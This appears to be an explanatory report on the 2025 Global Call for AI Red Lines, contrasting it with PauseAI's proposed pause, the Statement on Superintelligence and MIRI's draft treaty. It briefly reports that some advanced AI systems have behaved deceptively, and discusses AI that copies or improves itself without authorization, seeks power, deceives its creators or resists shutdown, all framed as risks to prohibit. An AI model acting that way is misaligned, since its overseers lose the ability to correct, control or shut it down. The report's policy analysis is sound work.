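# The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines and the Demands for a Pause or a Ban

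## What did the Global Call ask for, and what were others asking for?

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is an open appeal to the world's governments, dated 22 September 2025. Its signatories want states to agree on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. At the time, a handful of companies were training increasingly capable general-purpose AI systems. Several of them had the stated goal of building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many researchers, and some heads of those companies, think such systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or through loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

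The Global Call asked for a few firm prohibitions that would leave most AI development alone. Other campaigners who agreed about the danger wanted governments to halt the training of the most powerful systems, or to ban superintelligence until scientists could show that it was safe.

### The launch

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the appeal in New York at the high-level meeting for the United Nations' 80th anniversary. Three organizations backed it, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) is a Paris nonprofit that advises policymakers and does technical research. The Future Society is a nonprofit that has worked on AI governance since 2014. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is a research center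 at the University of California, Berkeley. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society were the lead organizers, and twenty other organizations joined as partners.

More than 200 people and 70 organizations had signed by the first day, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, among them Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, also signed. So did senior people at the companies whose products the red lines would bind: Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind; and Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer of Anthropic. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, later listed more than 300 people and 90 organizations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and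 the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The signatories were individuals and private bodies, and the call was addressed to governments.

Bengio brought the appeal before the UN Security Council the same week. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, a news report on the launch, warned that the signatories would find it hard to turn the appeal into action.

### The text

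The appeal is four paragraphs long and has fewer than 200 words. The organizers' launch post on a discussion forum, also titled *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, includes the full text and a long set of questions and answers.

The Global Call first grants that AI has immense potential for human wellbeing, then warns that it "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and could worsen a range of risks: engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, large-scale manipulation of people (children included), threats to national and international security, mass unemployment and systematic violations of human rights. The list is varied enough that a trade unionist, a biosecurity expert and a human rights lawyer could each find a reason to sign. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed, but explained in *AI red lines* on the day of the launch that he could not fully endorse the word "soon".

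In the second paragraph, the organizers write that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively and harmfully, while people continue to give them more freedom to act. Many experts, including some at the leading companies, therefore warn that over the next few years it will become "increasingly difficult to exert meaningful human control." This is the closest the appeal comes to mentioning human extinction, which many of its signatories fear. The organizers considered using the word "extinction" but left it out because they expected fewer people to sign if it was included.

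In its third paragraph, the Global Call turns to governments and presents red lines as a continuation of what states and companies have already accepted. Red lines should "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments", so that every provider of advanced AI answers to the same thresholds. A threshold is the measured level of capability or risk at which a red line takes effect. The corporate commitments date mainly from a 2024 summit in Seoul, where leading AI companies pledged to set out thresholds beyond which they would regard a risk as intolerable unless they had adequately reduced it. But each company sets its own thresholds. The organizers complained in the launch post that nothing prevents a company from setting them too high, or from setting none, and that careful companies then lose ground to careless ones.

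OpenAI's framework, one of the corporate policies the organizers cite, provides for halting further development once a model passes a critical level of cyberattack capability, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A red line of this sort can therefore include a limited pause, though it applies to only one company, and that company may rewrite it.

The Global Call urges governments to reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026 and to make sure the red lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

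Accounts of that demand differ by one word. Marcus quoted "international agreement" on the day of the launch, and Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) used the same phrase two days later. But *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a companion article on the OECD's website, describes a request for an "international political agreement". A political agreement can be a declaration that is not legally binding, whereas "robust enforcement mechanisms" sounds like a treaty. The launch post leans toward the weaker reading of the deadline, saying that by the end of 2026 there might be a UN General Assembly resolution, or a joint statement by ministers, that opened negotiations on a treaty.

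### What counts as a red line

The organizers define red lines as specific prohibitions on uses or behaviors of AI "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Red lines on use limit how people use AI, while red lines on behavior limit what an AI system does or is able to do.

The OECD article explains the difference between use and behavior red lines most clearly, by applying both to surveillance. Under a use red line, a police force may not deploy AI for mass surveillance of public spaces, even if the system it owns is capable of it. Under a behavior red line, the developer must build the system so that it will not carry out such surveillance at all. If a user asks an AI agent to keep the house secure, the agent must not track the neighbors' movements, even if that would help. It must also resist "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a system's safeguards.

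The two kinds of red line also differ in who has to prove what. A use red line works like most criminal law, in that the authorities catch the offender afterwards. For a behavior red line, the article puts the burden on developers, who would have to demonstrate with high confidence before release that their system will stay within the limit. It compares this to nuclear power, where operators must prove very low failure rates before they switch a plant on. According to the article, today's developers "probably" cannot meet that standard for many systems based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A strict behavior red line could therefore keep whole products off the market, though its effect would depend on how governments defined it and what proof they accepted.

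The launch post contains eight examples, four of each kind. The use red lines would prohibit:

- handing nuclear launch authority, or critical command decisions, to an AI system;
- deploying weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability;
- using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance;
- deploying AI systems that let users believe they are dealing with a human being.

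The behavior red lines would prohibit:

- the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can mount cyberattacks and disrupt critical infrastructure;
- deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, or that violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- developing or deploying systems that can copy themselves, or significantly improve themselves, without explicit human authorization;
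- developing systems that people cannot shut down at once if they lose meaningful control over them, a rule the organizers call the termination principle.

The organizers point out that several of these have precedents. The United States and China have already agreed to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands, and the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance.

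The examples are not sorted strictly by the definitions, since releasing a cyberattack agent is something a person does but is listed among the behaviors. A more useful division for the comparison with a pause is between examples that restrict what people do with finished systems and examples that restrict what they may build. Only the rules on self-copying and shutdown restrict development. The other six allow a company to train any system, provided that nobody uses or releases it in the forbidden way.

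People who signed the Global Call in September 2025 endorsed the idea of red lines and a deadline, but none of the eight examples it listed. The organizers wrote that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", and they left the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. The examples only show "the kind of boundaries" on which they thought many countries could agree. The organizers have since added two examples to the website, the safety of children and mass manipulation by systems more persuasive than human experts, and made the entry on cyberattacks much more detailed.

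### PauseAI's pause

Demands to slow AI development are older than the Global Call. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter that asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A pause is a halt to training or deploying the most capable AI systems, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. In May 2023 the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants a pause until certain conditions are met.

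PauseAI's proposal has gone through several versions. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". In the version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) no longer named a model and asked for "a temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems", to last "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control".

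It covers any system that meets at least one of three tests. The first is having more than 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The second is using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, in training. The third is an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models. Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images, stay legal.

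PauseAI wants individual countries, above all the United States, to start pausing "right now". It does not expect any country to stay paused alone while its rivals continue, so its main demand is a treaty. Under the treaty, an international agency would approve deployments and new training runs above a much lower size, for example a billion parameters, and inspectors would look for forbidden runs by tracking chips, monitoring energy use and visiting data centers. The treaty-making process is the least convincing part, because PauseAI wants it to be fast and immune to a veto by any single country but also regards the involvement of both the United States and China as crucial. Either country could therefore block the treaty by not taking part.

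PauseAI's proposed pause has no end date. It would last until developers could guarantee safety, and PauseAI accepts that it might be permanent, since nobody may ever find out how to do that. "Pause" is a mild word for this, and PauseAI's *FAQ* does refer to a "ban on more powerful general AI systems". In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026), da Rui and Fournes restated the demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, based on a binding treaty. They added that the pause is "an instrument, not our end goal", and that PauseAI would back a better way to prevent catastrophe if one appeared.

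### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, one month after the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It calls for a conditional ban, "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that governments should not lift until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

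The sentence includes no starting date, threshold, treaty or inspectorate, and does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. The definition of superintelligence also varies slightly. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, by Hardin (2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the Statement's short preamble has "essentially all". AI that meets the first definition might arrive much sooner than AI that meets the second.

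The institute did have a measurement for the second condition, a poll of Americans that it released with the Statement. Hardin reports that 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the existing unregulated development.

The Statement's prohibition sounds stronger than PauseAI's pause, but its immediate effect would have been weaker. About thirty models had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, so PauseAI's treaty would have stopped the leading companies' next big training runs. The Statement would have stopped none of them unless governments decided that those runs were steps in developing superintelligence. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, played the demand down further when he signed: "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He described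 it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Because the demand was open to interpretation, it probably attracted a wider range of signatories, from Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, set out what a prohibition would involve. A first version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a revised version published on 18 November 2025, contains fifteen articles with commentary.

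Under Article I, states may not "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence", and must prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. States must also forbid activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, because nobody can tell in advance which step would produce it. Most of the other articles define this second requirement in terms of things inspectors can count.

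Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, a limit one-tenth of PauseAI's. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

To enforce the limits, the draft requires owners to move any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week for a run of 10²² FLOP. A run a hundred times larger, 10²⁴ FLOP, would take them two years, so anyone trying to evade the limits with an unregistered cluster of that size would make little progress.

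A cap on computation becomes less effective, however, as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years, a training run at the cap would match one that had originally needed about 240 times as much computation. They therefore propose restricting research too, including work on training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose systems. They call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no way to avoid it.

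The United States and China would lead the coalition and jointly govern the treaty through an executive council. Members could impose sanctions on any state that tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined the treaty, and as a last resort could sabotage the facilities or attack them with military strikes. No other demand discussed here includes such a provision.

The limits would apply once the treaty entered into force, and under the earlier draft, states would then have 120 days to register and gather their chips. The halt might last decades. Conditions for lifting it could include a research field with years of success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. A state could leave on twelve months' notice, but under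 the earlier draft, a withdrawing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for all this does not exist, and offer the text as a direction for policy. In the first version, MIRI advised against taking smaller steps first because it thought the situation was already out of hand. The revised version includes a staged path, which, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), begins with a joint promise by the United States and China not to use AI for such purposes as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. That promise would be a use red line, or very close to one.

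| Demand | Date | What states would forbid | From when | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | 22 September 2025 | Uses and behaviors for governments to choose; eight examples | Agreement by the end of 2026 | No provision |
| PauseAI | 4 February 2025 | Training general AI above 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹² parameters or 86% on MMLU | At once in single countries; worldwide by treaty | Knowledge of how to build such systems safely, and democratic control |
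| *Statement on Superintelligence* | October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No date | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 18 November 2025 | Superintelligence, training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that leads toward it | Entry into force, after preparatory stages | Proven methods of alignment, controls on misuse, a monitored global project |

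The last column does not follow the order of severity. PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI all describe circumstances in which development could resume, whereas the Global Call's organizers define a red line as holding under any circumstances. The Global Call's prohibitions would cover far less of what AI companies do, but a government that accepted one would do so permanently.

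## Why did the organizers ask for a minimum?

The organizers asked for a minimum so that rival governments could accept it. The FAQ on the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, describes red lines as urgent, feasible and widely supported, but its argument is mostly about feasibility. It calls red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", because even governments that compete with each other want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. Segerie made the same point when he announced the campaign. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes him as saying that nations might not yet agree on what they want to do with AI, but they "must at least agree on what AI must never do".

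### The case for a small demand

Before the launch, Segerie explained in a forum discussion about AI safety campaigning why CeSIA was working on red lines. He thought the movement was badly coordinated, with, in effect, "everyone pushing their own idea", and that many more people agreed on the risks than on the solutions. He saw red lines as a policy that a coalition could push together, for three reasons. States would find them the most acceptable option, since even rivals gain from preventing the worst outcomes, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had shown during the Cold War. Research institutes, think tanks and advocacy groups endorsed them more widely than any other measure. Most AI companies had already accepted the principle at the Seoul summit. He added that the red lines proposed so far were "largely vague" and "not yet implementable".

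Only the reason about states bears directly on whether governments would agree. The evidence of wide support comes mostly from civil society. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the companion article on the OECD's website, cites a consultation for the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris and a poll of civil society, both of which gave priority to "clear and enforceable red lines for advanced AI". These results are good evidence that nonprofits would support the demand, but little evidence of whether the US or Chinese government would.

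The claim about states is inferred from their interests, but shared interests don't guarantee agreement. Two governments can both fear an engineered pandemic and still disagree about which AI models make one more likely, who should test those models, and what each side should give up. The proposed red lines also differ greatly in how much they would require states to give up. A state that never meant to let a machine launch its missiles loses almost nothing by promising not to. A ban on AI that significantly improves itself without authorization would restrict what companies in both countries are racing to build. Calling all of these red lines the lowest common denominator obscures how much harder some would be to accept.

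The organizers also use "minimum" in two senses. In the FAQ it means the least that every state would accept. In the OECD article, red lines are a "crucial minimum baseline" that stops countries and companies from competing by lowering their safety standards. Such a baseline only works if it is strict enough to restrain the most careless competitor, who is also the least willing to sign. So the organizers needed a demand that every state would accept but that was still strict enough to prevent this competition, and it isn't obvious that such a demand exists for every risk on their list.

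### Why "extinction" was missing

Some readers of the launch post noticed that the call did not mention human extinction, and one was disappointed. Segerie replied that the team had hesitated a lot over the word. They left it out because, in his judgment, most of the heads of state and organizations would have refused to sign, and the goal was "the broadest and most influential coalition possible". The call instead warns that people may lose "meaningful human control". Segerie described this loss of control as the precursor to most of the worst scenarios, including extinction, and said that advisers and early signatories had found it more concrete for policymakers and the public.

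Warning about loss of control instead of extinction does more than soften the text, because it shifts attention from the outcome to a step on the way there. Someone who finds extinction far-fetched can still object to a system that nobody can switch off, and someone who fears extinction wants to prevent that too. But the new wording conveys less of the scale of the danger. A minister who reads about losing control may picture a problem that better testing would fix, while a warning of extinction would make the minister decide whether to believe it.

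The limited evidence mostly suggests that Segerie was right about the heads of state. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, but the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* highlights only one former head of state, Kersti Kaljulaid of Estonia. Five former presidents and prime ministers signed *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration from The Elders, a group of retired leaders, and their allies. It describes the biological, chemical and nuclear risks as potentially "catastrophic" but goes no further.

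Segerie's claim about "most" of the leaders is plausible, but there are exceptions. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed the Global Call and, a month later, the Statement on Superintelligence, as Hardin reports. The statement warns of "potential human extinction", according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines and warned of existential risk in the same speech, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Türk represents a UN office, not a state, and Robinson left the presidency in 1997, so neither example shows that a serving head of government would have signed such a warning. But they do show that mentioning the risk was less of a barrier than it may have seemed to a small team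 collecting signatures.

### Why the text named no red line

The appeal's other large omission was the red lines themselves. Segerie wrote that including even one would have been politically risky, "likely suicidal for the whole project". The technical reason was that the core team was too unsure of the wording. Segerie thought some candidate wordings would do more harm than good, and at one point he was almost certain that including any concrete red lines would be a mistake.

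The technical reason, the difficulty of defining a red line, deserves more attention than it got because it would have applied even if every signatory had been willing. The OECD article gives the example of a red line against AI systems that seek power. The definition would have to settle whether a persuasive answer counts as seeking power, and whether a system crosses the line if it acquires more computing capacity to reach a harmless goal set by its user. The article suggests marking out what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area. It treats self-copying as an easier case because copying is an identifiable action. But a reader of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* launch post objected that evolutionary algorithms, an ordinary programming technique, already contain entities that copy themselves. Another replied that this is a long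 way from a program that spreads across the internet. Both are right, so a treaty would have to distinguish between these kinds of copying.

Segerie responded by proposing a different order, in which governments would first accept that there must be limits. Negotiators would then agree on the prohibitions, and a technical body would turn these into measurable thresholds and update them as the science changed. He compared this to the nuclear and aviation industries, where a limit might be a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. He wrote that he would not have cared if someone had added or removed a zero, as long as there was a threshold.

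The comparison is fair for a national regulator, which can pick a somewhat arbitrary number and impose it on every power plant in the country, but it is weaker for rival states. If an extra zero decides whether an American model is legal and a Chinese one is not, the two governments will fight over the number, and leaving it to a technical body moves the fight there. Critics went further and called the whole appeal empty.

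After the launch, the organizers began looking for the missing content. They report on the campaign's website that they held six workshops in five countries within six months, and that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at each: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. They think this may show that people are converging on what is unacceptable. However, all six were already in the Global Call or its list of examples, so participants who had read either would have arrived with them in mind. The six areas are also only topics, and people can agree that cyberattacks belong on the list without agreeing on which cyber tool a company must not release.

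### The commitments cited as support

The call is short and contains no red lines, so the organizers draw its substance from promises that others have already made. In the FAQ, they answer "no" to the question "Are we starting from scratch?" Relying on existing promises helps diplomatically, because a government that has already accepted a principle is only being asked to keep its word. How much this helps depends on what each party promised.

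#### The nuclear understanding

According to the FAQ, the United States and China have already agreed on the principle that states should not delegate "nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI. The agreement comes from a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) covers it in one sentence, in which the two leaders affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence doesn't define control or give either side a way to check on the other. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons. The readout doesn't mention the command-and-control decisions that the organizers include.

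The principle of human control over nuclear weapons is about as secure as any in the field. All five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes have affirmed it in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to build on it with resolution 80/23, which demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI, according to a United Nations summary. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favor. The United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom voted against, and China abstained.

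*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, sets out their reasons. The American, British and French governments complained that the text ignored the benefits AI might bring to these systems. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first. These objections don't contradict the sentence from Lima, because a state can let AI sort through its radar data and still leave the decision to launch with its president. But that is the trouble with relying on the sentence, since the nuclear powers' agreement about the final decision did not extend to a proposed rule for the systems that inform it.

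The American position had also changed with the government. In 2024 the United States voted for a separate resolution on military AI, and a year later it voted against a similar one, as Klare (2025) points out in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In its *Explanation of vote* on the later text, the United States promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but it welcomed talks with other nations outside the UN, so part of its objection was to the forum. If a promise is recorded only in the readout of a meeting, the next president can easily interpret it narrowly.

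An RSIS commentary draws a more hopeful lesson from the same vote. The resolution was not legally binding, and the nuclear powers would have had little reason to oppose it if such texts had no effect. The commentary suggests they wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. This supports the organizers' approach, since they too hoped to create expectations, but it also suggests that the most powerful states may oppose such texts.

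#### The UNESCO recommendation

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted their recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021. The United States was not a member then, having left in 2018, and did not return until 2023. The recommendation is not legally binding, so governments could support it without passing a ban or dismantling a camera network. In the FAQ, the words "adopted by all 193 UNESCO member states" come right after the proposed prohibition, and a hurried reader could conclude that 193 countries have outlawed mass surveillance.

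#### The Seoul commitments

Twenty organizations signed the companies' pledge at Seoul in May 2024, according to the OECD article, and 27 countries and the European Union issued a ministerial statement in similar terms. The organizers complained mainly that each company chooses its own threshold, but the pledge's exception for risks that are "adequately mitigated" matters just as much. The organizers define a red line as holding under any circumstances. The exception lets a company that reaches its threshold carry on once it has reduced the risk enough, so a company could keep the pledge without accepting any prohibition.

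Mary Robinson, who later signed the Global Call, responded to the summit in a statement published by The Elders, saying that AI risks "cannot be left to voluntary agreements between corporations and a small number of nations". The organizers shared her view and wanted governments to turn the pledges into common rules. By September 2026 they had not succeeded. In the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued jointly with AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society wrote that "the companies set, measure, and judge their own limits".

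#### The Beijing statement

The text closest to what the organizers want came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the hosts' account, reports that the participants wanted to prohibit the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. These prohibitions on development are stricter than most of the Global Call's examples.

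The scientists and governance experts who agreed to the Beijing statement could not commit any government. Senior Chinese officials met the group the next day and, according to the hosts, "expressed enthusiasm", which falls well short of adopting a policy. Many of the participants, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield, later signed the Global Call, so citing the Beijing statement as support for the call counts some of the same people twice.

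Governments have given the least backing to the rules that address the organizers' greatest worries. For the rule against self-copying, the FAQ cites the consensus of Chinese and American scientists. For the rule that people must always be able to shut a system down, it cites the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 document supported by experts and civil society groups. The FAQ does list some binding law, including the European Union's AI Act, but the bans it mentions there concern applications of AI and apply only within the EU. It also counts America's AI Action Plan as a precedent because the plan calls for a system of evaluations that somebody could later use to set thresholds, but that call doesn't commit the government to prohibiting any AI.

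### From a principle to a rule

Autonomous weapons are on the organizers' list and diplomats have discussed them for years, so they are a good test of whether agreement on a principle leads to agreement on a rule. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows how popular the principle is at the General Assembly. Yet in November 2026, UN talks on these weapons ended with a decision to hold more talks and no firm commitment to restrict them, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

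The organizers' example would ban weapons that kill "without meaningful human control". The appeal uses the same phrase in place of extinction. The phrase is easy to support because it leaves open how much control is enough. An officer who approves each target has control, and perhaps so does one who approves a list of targets in the morning and then leaves. RSIS notes that in the nuclear case, too, states still have to define human control and decide what qualifies as oversight.

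Serving leaders used similar language a year after the Global Call. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September with 22 names, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, states that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." This supports Segerie's choice of words, although nothing shows that the leaders got them from him. But the text contains no prohibition. It asks companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing, asks governments to coordinate their standards, and invites UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China was on the list. If this was the most that a group of willing governments could agree to sign, their lowest common denominator in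 2026 fell short of a red line.

The organizers' method suits a petition better than a treaty. Every signature strengthens a petition, whatever the signer had in mind, and nobody has to find out whether Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and a human rights campaigner would draw the same line. Treaty negotiators have to find out whether states would. If the states can't agree, negotiators can word the treaty vaguely, but then each state decides for itself whether it is complying.

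### What breadth achieved

The Global Call did very well as a petition. The signatories listed on its website include Nobel laureates in economics, a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, Chinese research institutes, OpenAI's chief scientist, and PauseAI, which wants to halt much of what OpenAI does. They probably would not all have signed a call for any specific prohibition. Even this minimal call took far longer than planned. Some of Segerie's colleagues had expected to finish within ten days of the Paris summit in February 2025, and he admitted that his own, more cautious estimate was off by an order of magnitude.

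The organizers counted about 300 media mentions, including in the BBC, *Le Monde*, *El País*, *The Hindu* and *The New York Times*. Much of the coverage was probably due more to the signatories' names than to the proposal. *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), an AFP news agency report in the Malaysian newspaper *The Star*, began with the Nobel Prize winners and then mentioned the scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bengio presented the appeal to the Security Council within days. Segerie considered headlines about Nobel laureates who wanted global regulation "already pretty good, even if the policy never gets realized", and by that standard the broad text succeeded.

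A later campaign gives some idea of how much support the Global Call might have lost by making a specific demand. In September 2026, AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society published a statement asking governments to restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build better AI systems, until developers can do it safely. Four days later it had the support of 22 organizations and nine individuals, none of them a Nobel laureate or former head of state. The Global Call had started with more than 200 people and 70 organizations. The comparison is loose, because the team behind the Global Call had spent months collecting names before the launch, and the later text was presented as a statement by experts in AI governance. Still, the difference is in the direction Segerie would have predicted.

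## How did the organizers deal with people who wanted a pause or a ban?

The organizers accepted campaigners for a pause or a ban as signatories but did not adopt their demands. They shared a stage with the head of the Future of Life Institute and later suggested adapting parts of MIRI's draft treaty. They seem to have said almost nothing in public about the Statement on Superintelligence, which came out a month after their own appeal.

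### Who got onto the list

The website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists PauseAI as a signatory organization, along with Conjecture, a London AI company whose co-founder, Connor Leahy, campaigns against building superintelligence. Three well-known individuals with similar fears also signed. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is president of the Future of Life Institute. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the future of AI.

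The organizers invite people and organizations "of significant standing or achievement" to apply to sign through a form, and say they review every submission before publishing it. They could therefore have kept PauseAI off the list, but they included it. There is no record of who approached whom, so the evidence does not show that the organizers courted PauseAI.

The organizers gave these campaigners less prominence than other supporters. Of the eight supporters whose comments introduce the appeal on the website, none comes from PauseAI or Conjecture, and Tegmark, Yampolskiy and Kokotajlo are missing as well. The organizers chose people such as Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the chemical weapons watchdog, and Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the UN General Assembly. Stuart Russell, who comes closest to the campaigners' alarm, writes that highly capable AI could be the most significant event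 in human history, and that world powers must "ensure it is not the last". The selection was sensible for an appeal to foreign ministries, since a diplomat will probably listen to Üzümcü sooner than to a protest group.

PauseAI is a protest group. According to its FAQ, it announced its first protest, outside OpenAI, on 5 May 2023. It is now on the same list as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and senior people at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

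Transformer pointed out at the launch that the chief executives of the three companies had not signed. Yet all three, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Segerie left out "extinction" to keep heads of state on board. The difficulty with the heads of AI companies was evidently different, since they had been willing to warn of extinction when the text asked for no particular rule.

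### Why PauseAI and Conjecture signed

Neither PauseAI nor Conjecture appears to have explained publicly why it signed a milder call than its own. There is little evidence of Conjecture's reasons, but the FAQ shows that signing would have been easy for PauseAI.

PauseAI and the organizers both blame market competition for a "race to the bottom" in which companies sacrifice safety. PauseAI wants governments to stop this with international rules. It argues that China would want a treaty that guaranteed other nations would also stop and had strong enough enforcement. The organizers similarly bet that rivals will cooperate to avoid a shared disaster, though PauseAI's plan depends far more on such cooperation. PauseAI already had a habit of supporting weaker demands without giving up its own. For example, it applauds OpenAI and Google for asking for international regulation but says the current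 proposals would not prevent a catastrophe.

Signing also did not commit PauseAI to anything it opposed. The text of the Global Call contains nothing against a pause, and the organizers warn on the website that their answers "may not capture every signatory's individual views". PauseAI may have signed because it saw red lines as a first step, or because it wanted to be listed alongside so many Nobel laureates.

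The two groups differed more on method. PauseAI wants a growing public movement and holds that peaceful protest can change public opinion, votes and corporate behavior. The organizers collected signatures from prominent people. When a reader of the launch post argued that change had to come from the streets and that ordinary people should stop using AI, Segerie replied, "Doubts". He asked why people would stop using it, and added that surveys already found many of them opposed to AI and that nothing seemed to have come of it. He was responding to the reader's proposal, not to PauseAI, which asks for a treaty and does not call for a consumer boycott. Still, since he thought public opposition had achieved so little, he had an obvious reason to spend his time seeking support from people such as former presidents.

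### The Future of Life Institute at the UN

CeSIA (2025) announced in the launch press release that the organizers would present the call on 25 September at AI Safety Connect, a meeting held during the UN General Assembly. AI Safety Connect is the project of Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, who were close to the campaign. Both are co-founders of The Future Society, and Miailhe had signed the Global Call.

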